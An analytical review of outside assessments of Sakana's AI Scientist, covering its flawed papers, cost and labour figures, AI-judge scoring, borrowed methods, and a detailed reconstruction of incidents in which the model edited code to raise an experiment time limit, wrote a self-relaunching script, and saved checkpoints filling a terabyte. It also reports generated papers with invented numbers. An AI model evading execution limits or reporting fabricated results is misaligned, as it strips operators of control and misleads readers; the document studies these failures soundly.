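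These counts contain a mistake. According to the study, the nine papers the program rejected included four that people had accepted. But if people had rejected the one paper the program accepted, the nine must have included all five of the papers that people had accepted.

In either case, ten papers are too few to say much about accuracy, and the result is close to what Sakana's own validation would predict. With the error rates that GPT-4o's recommendations had in that validation, the program would accept between one and two of the ten papers on average, and would reject all five accepted papers about a quarter of the time. Beel and colleagues report the program's recommendations but not how the papers did at the threshold of 6, which the "near-human" claim is based on. Their test therefore confirms that the reviewer is harsh but doesn't test that claim.

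### Twenty-five hours of human work

The fees for GPT-4o came to $42, an average of $6 a paper. The study's often-quoted range of $6 to $15 combines that Siegen average with Sakana's own price, which the researchers thought realistic for more complex experiments.

Baumgart and his colleagues spent about five hours installing the system, 15 on the template, and roughly ten more thinking up seed ideas, reviewing the output and refining results. Leaving out the installation, that is 25 hours, or about 3.5 hours for each of the seven papers. Even at a student wage of $15 an hour, the labor would have cost $375, nine times as much as the model.

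The researchers estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, so they call the AI Scientist 3 to 11 times faster than a person. They did not time anyone doing the work. The advantage also depends on how many papers share one template. If the ten hours of other work grow in proportion to the number of papers n, the human time per paper is

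$$h(n) = \frac{15}{n} + \frac{10}{7}$$

This gives 3.6 hours per paper for seven papers, 1.7 hours per paper for fifty, and more than 16 hours for a single paper. Someone who wanted only one paper would save little or no time compared with an experienced researcher, who would probably write a better one.

These hours also don't include correcting the papers' mistakes. Dividing them by the three papers without wrong numbers gives more than eight hours per paper, and those three still had few references and no measure of uncertainty.

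The 3.5 hours are the time that people put in. Deutsche Welle's *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) wrongly presents them as the time the AI needed to do a student's work.

The AI Scientist could work from the launch command to the finished file without anyone stepping in, which earlier research software rarely did for a whole paper. But people had already chosen the question, the data, the algorithm and the metric, and had written a working experiment. Afterwards, somebody had to read the code to discover that e had never changed. The system automated the production of papers but not the work of finding out whether they were right, which was essential for these papers. WING wrote that the system's weaknesses needed "much handholding from us".

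The later template-free version removes most of the preparation, but people still have to do some of the checking. For the workshop submissions, Lu and colleagues had people pick the most promising outputs at each stage. One criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, which it failed to do in the e-fold experiment. Nobody edited the chosen papers, and Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three among many others. A user would still have had to decide which three to submit.

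### How far the results generalize

The study covers one dataset, one small template, one language model and one operator. The model, GPT-4o, was a mediocre choice. In Sakana's runs it finished a smaller share of its experiments than the other models did, and Sakana's team preferred the papers by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The AI Scientist might therefore have done better in the Siegen test with Claude.

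Baumgart's inexperience is less of a problem. The researchers describe their setup time and usability findings as lower bounds, reasoning that a typical user would know more. The hours of work should be an upper bound, since an expert would probably have been faster. The operator's skill also had little influence on mistakes that GPT-4o made after the launch. The code is public, so others can check these mistakes.

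Another Siegen student later repeated the test with the same dataset and model. *AI Scientist in Practice* reports that three of eight experiments failed and that the novelty check passed four of five ideas that were already known. Later edits changed even less of the code than before, at most 0.3%. The five finished papers had a median of four references, and one, about batch sizes, cited irrelevant work on the transformer. Two of the five tested the same technique, L1 regularization, which pushes small numbers in the model to zero. Several papers contained empty frames with file names where the plots should have been. Each paper took about three hours of running time and cost about €9.

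This makes it unlikely that the original findings were a fluke of one set of runs. But the rerun was coursework for a class that Beel helped teach. It used the same type of model and had the same goal of saving energy, so it gives little evidence of how the AI Scientist would do on another subject. Its author also judged novelty informally, without a systematic search.

The publication history doesn't strengthen the evidence much. The first preprint appeared on 20 February 2025, and SIGIR Forum's *June 2025* (2025), the contents page of an issue on information retrieval (the study of search and recommendation), lists the article under "Opinion Papers". Much of it consists of proposals for universities, publishers and conferences. The title changed from a question about "wishful thinking" to *Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?*, but the main figures in the published abstract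 are the same as in the preprint. The first preprint listed manual adaptations for hardware and troubleshooting among the study's limitations. The later one left them out, although they are part of the human effort the study set out to measure.

### What Sakana had already disclosed

Most of the faults were not news to anyone who had read the whole of the 2024 paper:

| Finding at Siegen | What Sakana's team had reported |
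|---|---|
| All 12 ideas labelled novel, at least four of them known | Models tend to overestimate the novelty of their ideas |
| 5 of 12 ideas failed to run | About half of GPT-4o's ideas failed after passing the novelty check |
| e stuck at 2, no new baseline | Faulty implementations and unfair comparisons |
| 4 of 7 papers with wrong or invented numbers | Invented details are common, but no counts |
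| 4 of 7 papers with structural faults | Missing sections, missing images and unreadable plots |
| 9 of 10 human papers rejected | GPT-4o's recommendations reject most accepted papers |
| 25 hours of human work | No figure |

The researchers acknowledge that Sakana described limitations, but argue that most readers of its announcement would think the system was fully functional. That's a fair criticism of the publicity, though one quotation they use to support it may be misattributed. They quote Sakana as saying that the AI Scientist needs no human intervention "except for initial preparation", but their reference leads to a website with a different address from the company's own.

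Sakana AI does not appear to have replied to the study. According to a 2025 blog post by Beel for his research group at Siegen, the Intelligent Systems Group, the AI Scientist's developers responded in a *Nature* feature to a separate complaint that generated papers reused other people's ideas without credit. They argued that many of these cases were the kind of omissions that human authors also make. The 2026 article by Lu and colleagues does not cite the Siegen study, though they acknowledge several of the same faults. The template-free system it describes can also load public datasets, which would help reduce the reliance on a single dataset.

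### The favorable conclusion

Despite the failings they found, Beel and colleagues call the AI Scientist a significant leap forward and a milestone. They compare its papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but consider it remarkable that a program can produce even that for a few dollars. They see its failings as technical hurdles and expect later systems to overcome them.

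They are much less positive about using it. In the same article, they say that such tools have little practical value at present and that venues should not yet accept papers generated entirely by AI. They describe the AI Scientist as, at best, a research assistant that needs a lot of supervision. They also want such systems to publish full logs of their prompts, code changes and abandoned runs, which would have made errors like the fixed e easier to trace.

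The researchers could consistently praise how far automation had come while criticizing the papers it produced, but their evidence supports the criticism better. Their claim that reviewers and instructors might mistake the papers for human work is plausible, but they never gave the papers to anyone who didn't know where they came from. They based their forecast that later systems would do better on the general progress of AI, not on anything they measured. That forecast has held up so far, as a paper by the template-free version scored high enough for a workshop in the same year. Beel (2026) called the evaluation an eye-opener and argued that recommender-systems researchers should build a fully autonomous laboratory of their own.

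## Other outside assessments

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* tested the system on a single subject. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran the 2024 system on 15 research proposals and compared its papers with those of four other systems.

One of the four systems was the 2025 version of the AI Scientist. CycleResearcher pairs a model that writes papers with a model that reviews them, both trained on real papers and reviews. Data-to-paper, from the Kishony lab at the Technion in Israel, starts from a dataset and looks for patterns worth testing. FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a commercial system in which four agents divide the work, with access to 160 Nvidia chips.

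### Five systems and three AI judges

The proposals came from FARS and dealt with AI safety and machine learning. Ravideshik and Kejriwal wrote programs to convert each proposal into the format each system needs, and used GPT-4o as the language model. The AI Scientist produced three papers per proposal, 45 in all. The researchers had a language model merge each set of three into one paper, and did the same for the 2025 version. FARS's own 15 papers served as the reference.

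GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored all 75 papers from 1 to 5. No human reviewers took part. These are the averages:

| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI Scientist | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 2025 version | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemini and Claude gave every paper by the AI Scientist and its successor the lowest possible score, so their scores can't show whether the successor was better. GPT-5.4 scored the 2024 system slightly higher, but the difference totals three points across 15 papers.

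Ravideshik and Kejriwal present the correlation of 0.91 between Gemini's and Claude's scores as evidence that automated evaluation is reliable. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the FARS papers and the rest, because both judges gave a 1 to almost every other paper. Their scores varied much only among the FARS papers, where the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.17. GPT-5.4 also scored the FARS papers highest, but by a much smaller margin, and its scores correlated weakly with those of both other judges (about 0.32).

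Language models may also share biases that have little to do with good research. FARS scored highest on clarity, averaging 2.87, compared with 2.00 for originality, rigor and significance. The set contained no human-written papers, so the results don't show how these judges would have scored an ordinary workshop paper.

The design also put the AI Scientist at a disadvantage. Ravideshik and Kejriwal used only proposals for which FARS had released code and data, so FARS had already turned each of them into a project. The AI Scientist normally starts from a working experiment that a person has prepared, but here it started from a converted proposal. Merging three papers on different ideas could also produce an incoherent paper, even if each of the three made sense. On a proposal about evaluating web-browsing agents, the judges complained that the "core methods were not operationalized", meaning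 the paper never turned the idea into a concrete procedure. The AI Scientist, the conversion or the merging could have caused this.

The study gives a second cost figure from outside Sakana AI. Producing a paper took 72 minutes and cost $16, which is closer to Sakana's own figure of $20 with GPT-4o than to the $6 reported at Siegen.

### Ten public papers, scored twice

Two other groups used DeepReviewer-14B, a language model trained to review papers, to score ten public AI Scientist papers from 1 to 10. These were probably the ten that Sakana's team had highlighted. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) reports an average score of 3.35, and DeepReviewer accepted none of the papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) reports an average of 3.30, with individual scores from 2.00 to 4.25.

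Both groups also scored the public papers of the same four other systems:

| System | Papers | Zhu and colleagues | Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zochi | 2 | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| AI Scientist | 10 | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| 2025 version | 3 | 2.33 | 2.75 |

The paper counts match, so the two groups probably scored the same papers. Even so, AI-Researcher's average differs by 0.68 between the two tests, so a half-point gap between systems is very weak evidence that one is better.

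In the test by Miyai and colleagues, DeepReviewer gave none of the 2025 version's three public papers more than 3.25. These low scores are odd, because the papers are probably the ones the team submitted to a workshop, where human reviewers scored one of them above the average acceptance threshold. Workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, which may explain some of the difference, but DeepReviewer may also score papers like these differently than people do.

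Both groups had a stake in the results. Several of Zhu's co-authors had helped build CycleResearcher, and Zhu led the work on DeepReviewer. Miyai and colleagues were presenting their own system, Jr. AI Scientist, whose three selected papers averaged 5.75.

The way they selected those papers is a good reason to be careful with all these scores. For one project, they chose a paper that DeepReviewer had rated 6, although the system had written others rated 6.25 and 6.50. They found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-rated papers, and concluded that review scores alone are not enough to evaluate generated papers.

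Zhu and colleagues used their scores to argue that systems of this kind have good ideas but can't carry out the experiments needed to test them. DeepReviewer's reviews criticized the experiments in all 28 papers they examined, but also raised concerns about novelty in 25 and theory in 24. The researchers did not report how often its reviews make the same criticisms of papers written by humans. DeepReviewer reads only the paper, so it can't distinguish a bad experiment from a good one with a bug.

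Their stronger evidence comes from PaperBench, a test in which models reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the AI Scientist's best papers, met 1.8% of the criteria for running the code and 0.7% of those for matching the published results. Reproducing a paper is much harder than the AI Scientist's task of editing a template, but the low scores are consistent with the faults in its experiments. They don't show that its ideas were good.

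### Borrowed methods

Gupta and Pruthi had two experts examine the ideas in the ten highlighted papers, with instructions to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts used a five-point scale. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers, and a 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. Two of the ten papers got a 5 and one got a 4. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed all three ratings.

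One of the 5s went to *DualDiff*, a diffusion paper that Sakana's team had called a radically different take on the dual-scale idea. Its method uses two "expert" networks to predict the noise, and learned weights determine how much each prediction counts. Gupta and Pruthi traced this method to *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, a paper by Park and colleagues from earlier in 2024. They described the weighting mechanism as identical in the two papers and matched *DualDiff*'s "diversity loss", an extra term in the training objective, to a similar term in the earlier paper. The AI Scientist had searched for papers to cite but did not cite Park and colleagues.

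"Plagiarism" may be too strong a word. Weighting the outputs of several expert networks is a standard design, and Gupta and Pruthi trace another part of *DualDiff*, the use of two resolutions, to a different paper. The model may have reproduced something from its training data or combined familiar parts independently. Either way, the paper presents a method as new when other people had largely worked it out. Sakana's developers have compared such cases to omissions that human authors also make.

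Testing that defense would require giving the same experts human-written papers with the same instructions, which Gupta and Pruthi did not do. They also encouraged high scores by telling the experts to start from the suspicion that a generated idea rephrases existing research. Across all 50 documents in the study, which came from two systems, researchers whose papers were the supposed sources lowered the score by two points or more in four cases. The confirmed ratings include these corrections, although researchers may be quick to recognize their own work in someone else's.

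The experts may also have missed some borrowing, because they had limited time and worked on language processing, while most of the ten papers were about diffusion or grokking. The ten papers were a showcase, so the rate of three in ten can't be applied to all 290.

A second experiment helps explain why the novelty check let such papers through. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to detect the copying. Each model recognized about 89% of the copies when given the original paper, but when they had to find it through Semantic Scholar, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%.

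The AI Scientist used both of these models and the same search engine, so this is fairly direct evidence that finding the earlier paper was harder than recognizing it. The search procedure differed, though, allowing at most five rounds instead of ten. Every proposal in the test was also a copy, so a model that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies the researchers submitted.

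### Criticism of the design

Some researchers criticized the AI Scientist's design without running it. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) objected that the AI Scientist and similar systems mostly search among variants of code that people have already written. For example, given a template that trains a small diffusion model on points in a plane, the AI Scientist will propose changes to that model but is unlikely to propose a new benchmark or question whether the task is worth studying.

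Jansen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, also acknowledge that limiting ideas to changes in existing code makes them more likely to run. An early version of their own idea generator didn't have this restriction, and nearly all its ideas were too complex or too open-ended for their system to implement. In CodeScientist, they compromised by having the model generate ideas by combining published papers with a library of short code examples. People then choose the most promising ideas and can add a few sentences of advice.

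They also object to judging a system by its papers. They found that their own system's papers could differ strongly from what its code did, so they had people review the papers, check the code and try to replicate the results. Of 19 candidate discoveries, six were at least minimally sound and slightly new. A similar code check could have exposed the bug in the AI Scientist's dual-scale paper.

Miyai and colleagues argue that the problem is the lack of a specific goal, because a system trying to automate all of science produces undirected results with little value. They had their own system, Jr. AI Scientist, improve on one published method instead. Both they and Jansen and colleagues wanted to get away from small, self-contained experiments, though their recommendations sound opposed. Jr. AI Scientist works on the real code of a published paper, which spans many files, whereas the 2024 system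 edits a single experiment file.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, also say that the templates and the limited management of experiments made the 2024 system inflexible. They tested only Agent Laboratory and the 2025 version, so the failures they measured can't be attributed to the 2024 system.

### What scientists thought of its value

Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University, questioned in August 2024 whether the AI Scientist could produce an interesting paper. In her article, which ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation, she argued that scientists want to learn things that differ significantly from what they already know, and that recognizing them takes judgment about the scope and value of a contribution. The AI Scientist replaces that judgment with a novelty check, which a trivial idea can pass, and an automated reviewer.

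Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, of the University of Washington, were harsher. Their online course on language models includes a lesson, also called *The AI Scientist*, in which they dismiss the system as hype. They object that it misreports its own methods. They also argue that papers only communicate findings and are not the real output of science, so producing more papers is no use without new findings. They contrast the system with DENDRAL, a Stanford project from the 1960s that was remarkably good at inferring the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. DENDRAL had a much narrower job, but chemists could check its answers.

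The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), an audio version of Scott Alexander's blog, gave a second-hand summary of expert opinion that October: the papers were trivial, poorly reasoned and sometimes made things up. It also reported the developers' defense that less than 10% of the output was hallucination. Even if that's right, it's not very reassuring. Suppose that a paper contains ten important numbers and each has an 8% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then

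$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

In the Siegen test, four out of seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Most papers can contain errors even when the error rate per statement is low.

The favorable assessments mainly praise the system's completeness, and none depends on the AI Scientist having discovered anything. Miyai and colleagues call it an early milestone because it showed that language models could generate ideas, run experiments and draft papers without help. Jansen and colleagues include it among several impressive systems that cover the whole research process. In *"The AI Scientist" and some metascientific considerations*, adapted from a December 2024 article for *Nikkei Science*, Shiro and Ryuichi treat the AI Scientist's release as a reason to start discussing how science should deal with automation, although they also discuss the technical hurdles that remained.

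### The burden on peer review

Verspoor also warned that papers costing $15 each could overwhelm the people who must check them. At the speed Ravideshik and Kejriwal measured, one copy of the AI Scientist could write 20 papers a day for $320. If three reviewers each spent three hours on every paper, reviewing one day's output would take 180 hours of other people's time.

In EdSurge's *Should AI Bots Do Scholarly Research?* (September 2024), the researcher Jutta Haider described AI-fabricated papers that her team had found on Google Scholar. Some were so bad that simple proofreading should have caught them, and Haider expected that many better ones had gone unnoticed. She blamed the pressure on academics to publish a lot. These papers were unrelated to the AI Scientist, but they show that some people were already submitting generated work without reading it properly.

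Luo and colleagues point out that the later acceptance of AI-generated papers at workshops and a major conference made this worse by giving dishonest researchers a reason to submit many questionable papers under their own names to pad their CVs. Gupta and Pruthi add that honest users would also create extra work, because reviewers would have to search for uncredited sources that the usual tools miss.

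Sakana's team themselves acknowledge in *The AI Scientist* that automatic submissions could overwhelm reviewers and lower the quality of published science. They say that papers and reviews written largely by AI must be labelled. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, from March 2025, the company still favored as much transparency as possible, but asked whether reviewers should judge the science on its merits first, to avoid bias against it. In its 2026 announcement of the *Nature* article, Sakana AI again acknowledged the burden on peer review, and said that it watermarks its generated papers and recommends that others do the same.

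Labels would help a conference that wants to limit generated papers or send them to a separate track. But they work only if submitters leave them on, and the people Luo and colleagues worry about have strong reasons to remove them. The AI Scientist's code is public, so anyone can remove the printed warning. Revealing the label only after reviewers have judged the science would also defeat much of its purpose, since they would already have done the work.

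Zhu and colleagues also propose a central archive for generated papers, software to detect them, and specialized AI reviewers to filter out the worst. An AI filter could probably reject many papers as weak as the AI Scientist's. It would be less useful against well-written papers with false results, which take human reviewers the most time to expose.

### Why the assessments differ

Every group that scored the AI Scientist's papers got an average well below the usual standard for acceptance. Sakana's reviewer gave all 290 papers an average of about 3.1 out of 10, and DeepReviewer gave the ten public ones about 3.3. This agreement is limited evidence because the scores all came from language models judging the text of the papers. The evidence from people is more independent. The Siegen researchers read code and the plagiarism experts searched the literature, and both groups found serious faults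 that the AI Scientist's own checks had missed.

Sakana's claim that a paper could reach the acceptance threshold is consistent with the low averages because it refers to the best of 290 papers. The novelty figures are also compatible, because The AI Scientist labelled 84% of its ideas as novel when its searches found no paper that it identified as the same, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking for the source of a method and had reason to keep searching. Zhu and colleagues blame implementation for the poor papers, but they based their view of the ideas' quality largely on studies of other systems. For the ten highlighted papers, the experts' findings suggest that the ideas were also part of the problem.

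## The edited time limit: what happened

When some of the AI Scientist's experiments ran past their time limit, the language model edited the code to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nearly everything known about this comes from the system's developers. They reported it in August 2024 in the "Safe Code Execution" passage of *The AI Scientist* and in "The AI Scientist Bloopers", a part of Sakana AI's announcement that also included screenshots of the edits.

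### Two accounts of the same incidents

The passage in the paper describes four kinds of incident. In some cases, when experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend it "arbitrarily". In one run, it added code that made the experiment script relaunch itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened. In another, it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network being trained) after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

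The announcement covers only the time limit and the relaunching script, and its wording is different:

| | Paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model edited the limit | "In some cases" | "In another case" |
| What it edited | "the code" | "its own code" |
| Whether the edit worked | It "attempted" the edit | It "tried" to make the edit |
| Relaunching script | Processes multiplied until a person intervened | The script called itself endlessly |
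| Checkpoints and libraries | Both included | Neither included |

The two accounts don't contradict each other about how often this happened, since the announcement may describe one of several cases. Neither makes clear whether any experiment got extra time.

The difference over what the model edited matters more. The model's job was to edit the experiment script, and changing a line there is very different from changing the runner script, which launches and stops the experiments. Elsewhere in the announcement, Sakana AI wrote that the system had been "modifying and launching its own execution script", which sounds as if it had rewritten the runner script.

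### Which limit the model edited

The most detailed attempt to settle this is a comment on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk. The commenter, who writes as nostalgebraist, compared Sakana AI's screenshots with the released code. He was responding to *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a 2024 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

In the released code, the time limit is in the runner script, which the model can't edit. The screenshot shows an edit to the experiment script instead. The edited code, which looks nothing like the limit in the runner script, compares the current time with a variable called `og_t0`. The released templates contain a variable with that name in their timing code, but none uses it to stop an experiment.

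The original code isn't public, but a limit of this kind would work roughly as follows, compared with the limit in the released runner script:

```
# Experiment script: the model can edit this
og_t0 = time.time()                  # record the starting time
during training:
    if time.time() - og_t0 > limit:
        stop

# Runner script: the model cannot edit this
run "python experiment.py --out_dir=run_2"
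stop it after 7,200 seconds
```

nostalgebraist inferred that an earlier version of the template had its time limit inside the experiment script, and that the model raised that one. If so, the model changed part of a file it had been told to edit, and Sakana AI's phrase "its own execution script" is misleading.

The screenshot clearly supports the claim about which file the model edited. The earlier template is a reasonable guess, but the model may instead have added the time check itself in a previous edit, since it could add any code to the experiment script.

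Whether the edit could have worked depends on where the time limit was set. If the only limit was inside the experiment script, raising it would have given the experiment more time. If the runner script already had its own limit, the experiment would still have stopped after 7,200 seconds.

The screenshot contains weak evidence that a program outside the experiment script enforced the time limit. The message "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds" appears just before the model's proposal and reads like output from a program supervising the run. The 7200-second figure also matches the limit in the published settings. But a check inside the script could have produced a similar message.

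The model then proposed modifying the experiment script to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". This fits the team's complaint that the model didn't try to shorten the run.

### What the model had been told

The paper's appendix reproduces the opening prompt for experiments, which doesn't mention a time limit or put any part of the experiment script off limits. nostalgebraist found no such instruction in the released prompts or code comments either. He acknowledged that the older code might have had a note beside the limit, but nobody outside the team can check this.

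The released system gives the model no information about the time limit until an experiment exceeds it. The program then reports the time-out to Aider the same way it reports a crash, as a problem to fix by editing the code. The prompt doesn't specify whether the limit is a rule or just another setting in the experiment.

The model could have sped up the experiment by training a smaller network or making fewer updates, but either change could have made the results harder to compare with the stored baseline. It could also have looked for inefficient code, which would have avoided this problem. The screenshots don't show why the experiment was slow, so it's unclear whether there was an easy way to speed it up.

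A person might sensibly raise the limit, for example on a slow machine. Whoever runs the program can decide to allow the extra computing time, but the AI Scientist had no way to request it.

### The relaunching script

The record is clearer for the script that launched itself. The screenshot shows the model's output, which described the change as a way to make the next experiment start automatically when the current one finished. The change was unnecessary because the runner script already did this.

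nostalgebraist traced the mistake to the opening prompt. It tells the model that "we will run the command" after each change, then adds in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. The team meant that the edited script had to work when the runner script launched it with that command. The model could have misread this as an instruction to put the command in the script.

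This explanation fits both the prompt and the model's stated reason, so it's more convincing than any reconstruction of the time-limit edit. It's still uncertain, because a model's stated reason for an edit may not be what led to it, and because the model should have understood from the words "we will run" that something else would launch the script.

Every new copy of the script also contained the command, so each copy could start another. If each one waited for the next to finish, none would end and the number of open processes would keep growing.

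A time limit might not have stopped this, because a simple limit in the runner script normally ends the process the script launched, but not necessarily any others that process started. That may be why someone had to stop them by hand.

The paper places the relaunching code in the experiment script, although Mowshowitz described the incident as the AI creating new instances of itself. The script only trains a small network and does not include the large language model that drives the AI Scientist. Copies of the script could repeat the experiment and use up computing power, but they couldn't propose ideas or write new code as the AI Scientist does.

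### Checkpoints and libraries

Researchers often save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a crash or examine the network later. Saving one after every update is almost always wasteful, because consecutive checkpoints are nearly identical.

It doesn't take a large network to fill a terabyte this way. Suppose that a network has 10 million parameters and each takes up four bytes. One checkpoint is then 40 megabytes, and 25,000 of them add up to a terabyte:

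$$10^7 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \times 25{,}000 = 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

The team did not report the size of the network or the number of updates in the actual run. The model could have caused the problem with a single misplaced line, such as a save command inside the training loop with no condition limiting how often it saved.

The team also gave few details about the libraries. In Python, importing a library means loading code that is normally already on the machine, while installing one usually means downloading it. The paper mentions only imports, but Mowshowitz wrote that the system was "downloading bizarre Python libraries".

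When Oshima ran the released system, he found that it kept installing new libraries during experiments, and he recommended running it inside Docker, software that isolates a program in a container. His finding makes downloads during Sakana AI's own runs more plausible, but doesn't show that they happened.

Downloading a Python library is riskier than importing one the user has already installed. Anyone can publish a library, and its code normally runs with the same permissions as the experiment, so a model that downloads an unfamiliar one could bring in malicious code.

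### Gaps in the record

nostalgebraist could not match the screenshots to anything in the released experiment logs. The README file (the instructions that accompany the code) for *The AI Scientist* states that the team shared all runs and data from the paper. The incidents in the screenshots therefore probably happened in earlier test runs, which would also explain the unfamiliar time check. But nostalgebraist described his search only briefly, and he could have missed something in such a large collection of files.

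He also opened an issue on the project's GitHub page to ask for clarification. Sakana AI does not appear to have published an answer. Lu and colleagues don't mention the episode in the main text or methods section of their 2026 article, though they give the same limit of 7,200 seconds and the same four repair attempts for the template-based system.

It's therefore unknown how often the model edited the limit. In the twelve published runs, 515 ideas passed the novelty check, and each could lead to up to 20 executions of the experiment script (five experiments with four attempts each). Comparing edits with time-outs would be more useful, since there was no reason to extend a limit that hadn't been reached. Three edits would suggest a strong tendency if there were five time-outs, but a rare mistake if there were 500. The team didn't report the number of edits or the number of time-outs.

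They also didn't identify the language model or the template involved. The edits could have come from any of the four models in the published runs, or from one that the team used only in testing. This makes it impossible to tell whether the behavior was typical of models at the time or peculiar to one of them.

It is also unknown whether any paper used results from an experiment with an extended time limit. If one did, its comparison with the baseline could have been unfair.

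The team could probably answer most of these questions. If the saved files from the runs in the screenshots still exist, they should contain the code before and after each edit. The log of messages between the runner script and Aider would show where the limit was and what happened on the next attempt.

### What sandboxing would have prevented

The team blamed the incidents on "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the code the model wrote from the rest of the machine. They recommended running the system in a container, blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage. The README also warns users about dangerous packages, web access and extra processes.

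The storage limit the team recommended would have stopped the checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte. Restricted internet access would have prevented most downloads of new libraries, but not imports of libraries already on the machine. A container would have made the relaunching script easier to stop, because shutting down the container ends every process inside it. Keeping the processes from multiplying would have required a cap on their number, which the team's recommendations didn't mention.

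None of the three recommendations would have stopped the model from raising a limit inside the experiment script. A container restricts what a program can do to the rest of the machine, but the model could still have edited the script. The solution is to enforce the limit from somewhere the model can't edit, as the released runner script does. In the announcement, Sakana AI suggested sandboxing as a remedy for both the relaunching and the time-limit edits, without distinguishing between the two problems.

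The README includes instructions for a Docker container, but a community member contributed the container, and its file is in a folder called "experimental". The example commands don't restrict internet access, storage or the number of processes, and Docker doesn't normally restrict them by default. The commands also pass the user's OpenAI key into the container, where code written by the model could read it. A user who copied these commands would get some isolation but would still need to add the other protections.

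The recommended internet restriction is also hard to apply to the whole system, because The AI Scientist needs to contact Semantic Scholar and the company that hosts its language model. It would be safer to run only the experiment script in a container with no internet access and keep the outer program and its keys outside the container. The user would then have to install any libraries and data in advance.

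### The repairs the team welcomed

The team also credited the "lack of guardrails" with some good results. Their main example was the missing results folder in the grokking template, an error the AI Scientist fixed whenever it occurred in a run that produced a paper. They were also pleased by unexpected plots, such as one in the dual-scale paper showing how the weights of the two branches changed.

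The claim about the folder is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only successful runs. A run that didn't fix the error couldn't save its results or lead to a normal paper, so it would have been left out. The team didn't report whether the missing folder caused any of the failed grokking experiments.

The model could also have made these repairs inside a sandbox, since a program in a container can still create a folder in its own workspace or draw a new plot. It needed permission to rewrite the experiment and plotting scripts, and that same permission let it edit a time limit in the experiment script. The team could have kept the useful repairs and made that edit ineffective by enforcing the limit in the runner script.

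## How commentators interpreted the episode

Most of the argument about the time-limit edit has turned on two ideas from AI safety research, instrumental convergence and specification gaming.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or continued operation. More money, for example, would help both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win a yacht race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines convergent instrumental goals as sub-goals that an agent pursues only because they help it reach a wide range of final goals. The worry is that a capable AI with a harmless goal might still resist shutdown, or take resources that people need, because doing so would help it achieve that goal.

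Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task in a way its designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent earned its reward by standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program checking for success accepted it.

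The NetHack agent exploited a gap in one task. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that an agent would try to get more time or computing power whatever its task.

### Mowshowitz: an early case of resource-seeking

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Mowshowitz treated the incidents as a real, if tiny, case of instrumental convergence. He summed them up as "more compute, more storage, more copies of itself", all to write a science paper. His best argument is that a system with the modest goal of writing machine-learning papers sought longer runs, a terabyte of storage and extra processes, when nobody had asked for any of the three. He agreed that the example was harmless and was glad of it, since it gives people a warning before the real problem arrives.

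Together, the incidents are weaker evidence than they look, because the team reported the ones that had surprised them. A script that saved too few checkpoints or stopped too early would also have a bug, but it would be unlikely to appear in a passage about safe code execution. A fair count would include the edits that used fewer resources than the template did.

Only the time limit incident fits the thesis well. A resource is instrumental if it helps an agent reach its goal, and more time could have helped an experiment finish. A terabyte of nearly identical checkpoints did not help, and nostalgebraist attributed that incident to plain stupidity. The extra processes were copies of the experiment, not of the AI Scientist.

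Mowshowitz also collected others' reactions. Anders Sandberg compared the incidents to the behavior of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s. He was less sure than Mowshowitz that the edit was instrumental convergence, and thought much depended on how well the model understood what it was trying to do. One commenter added that the models of the time were generally bad at situational awareness (knowing what they are and their circumstances), which was a further reason for doubt.

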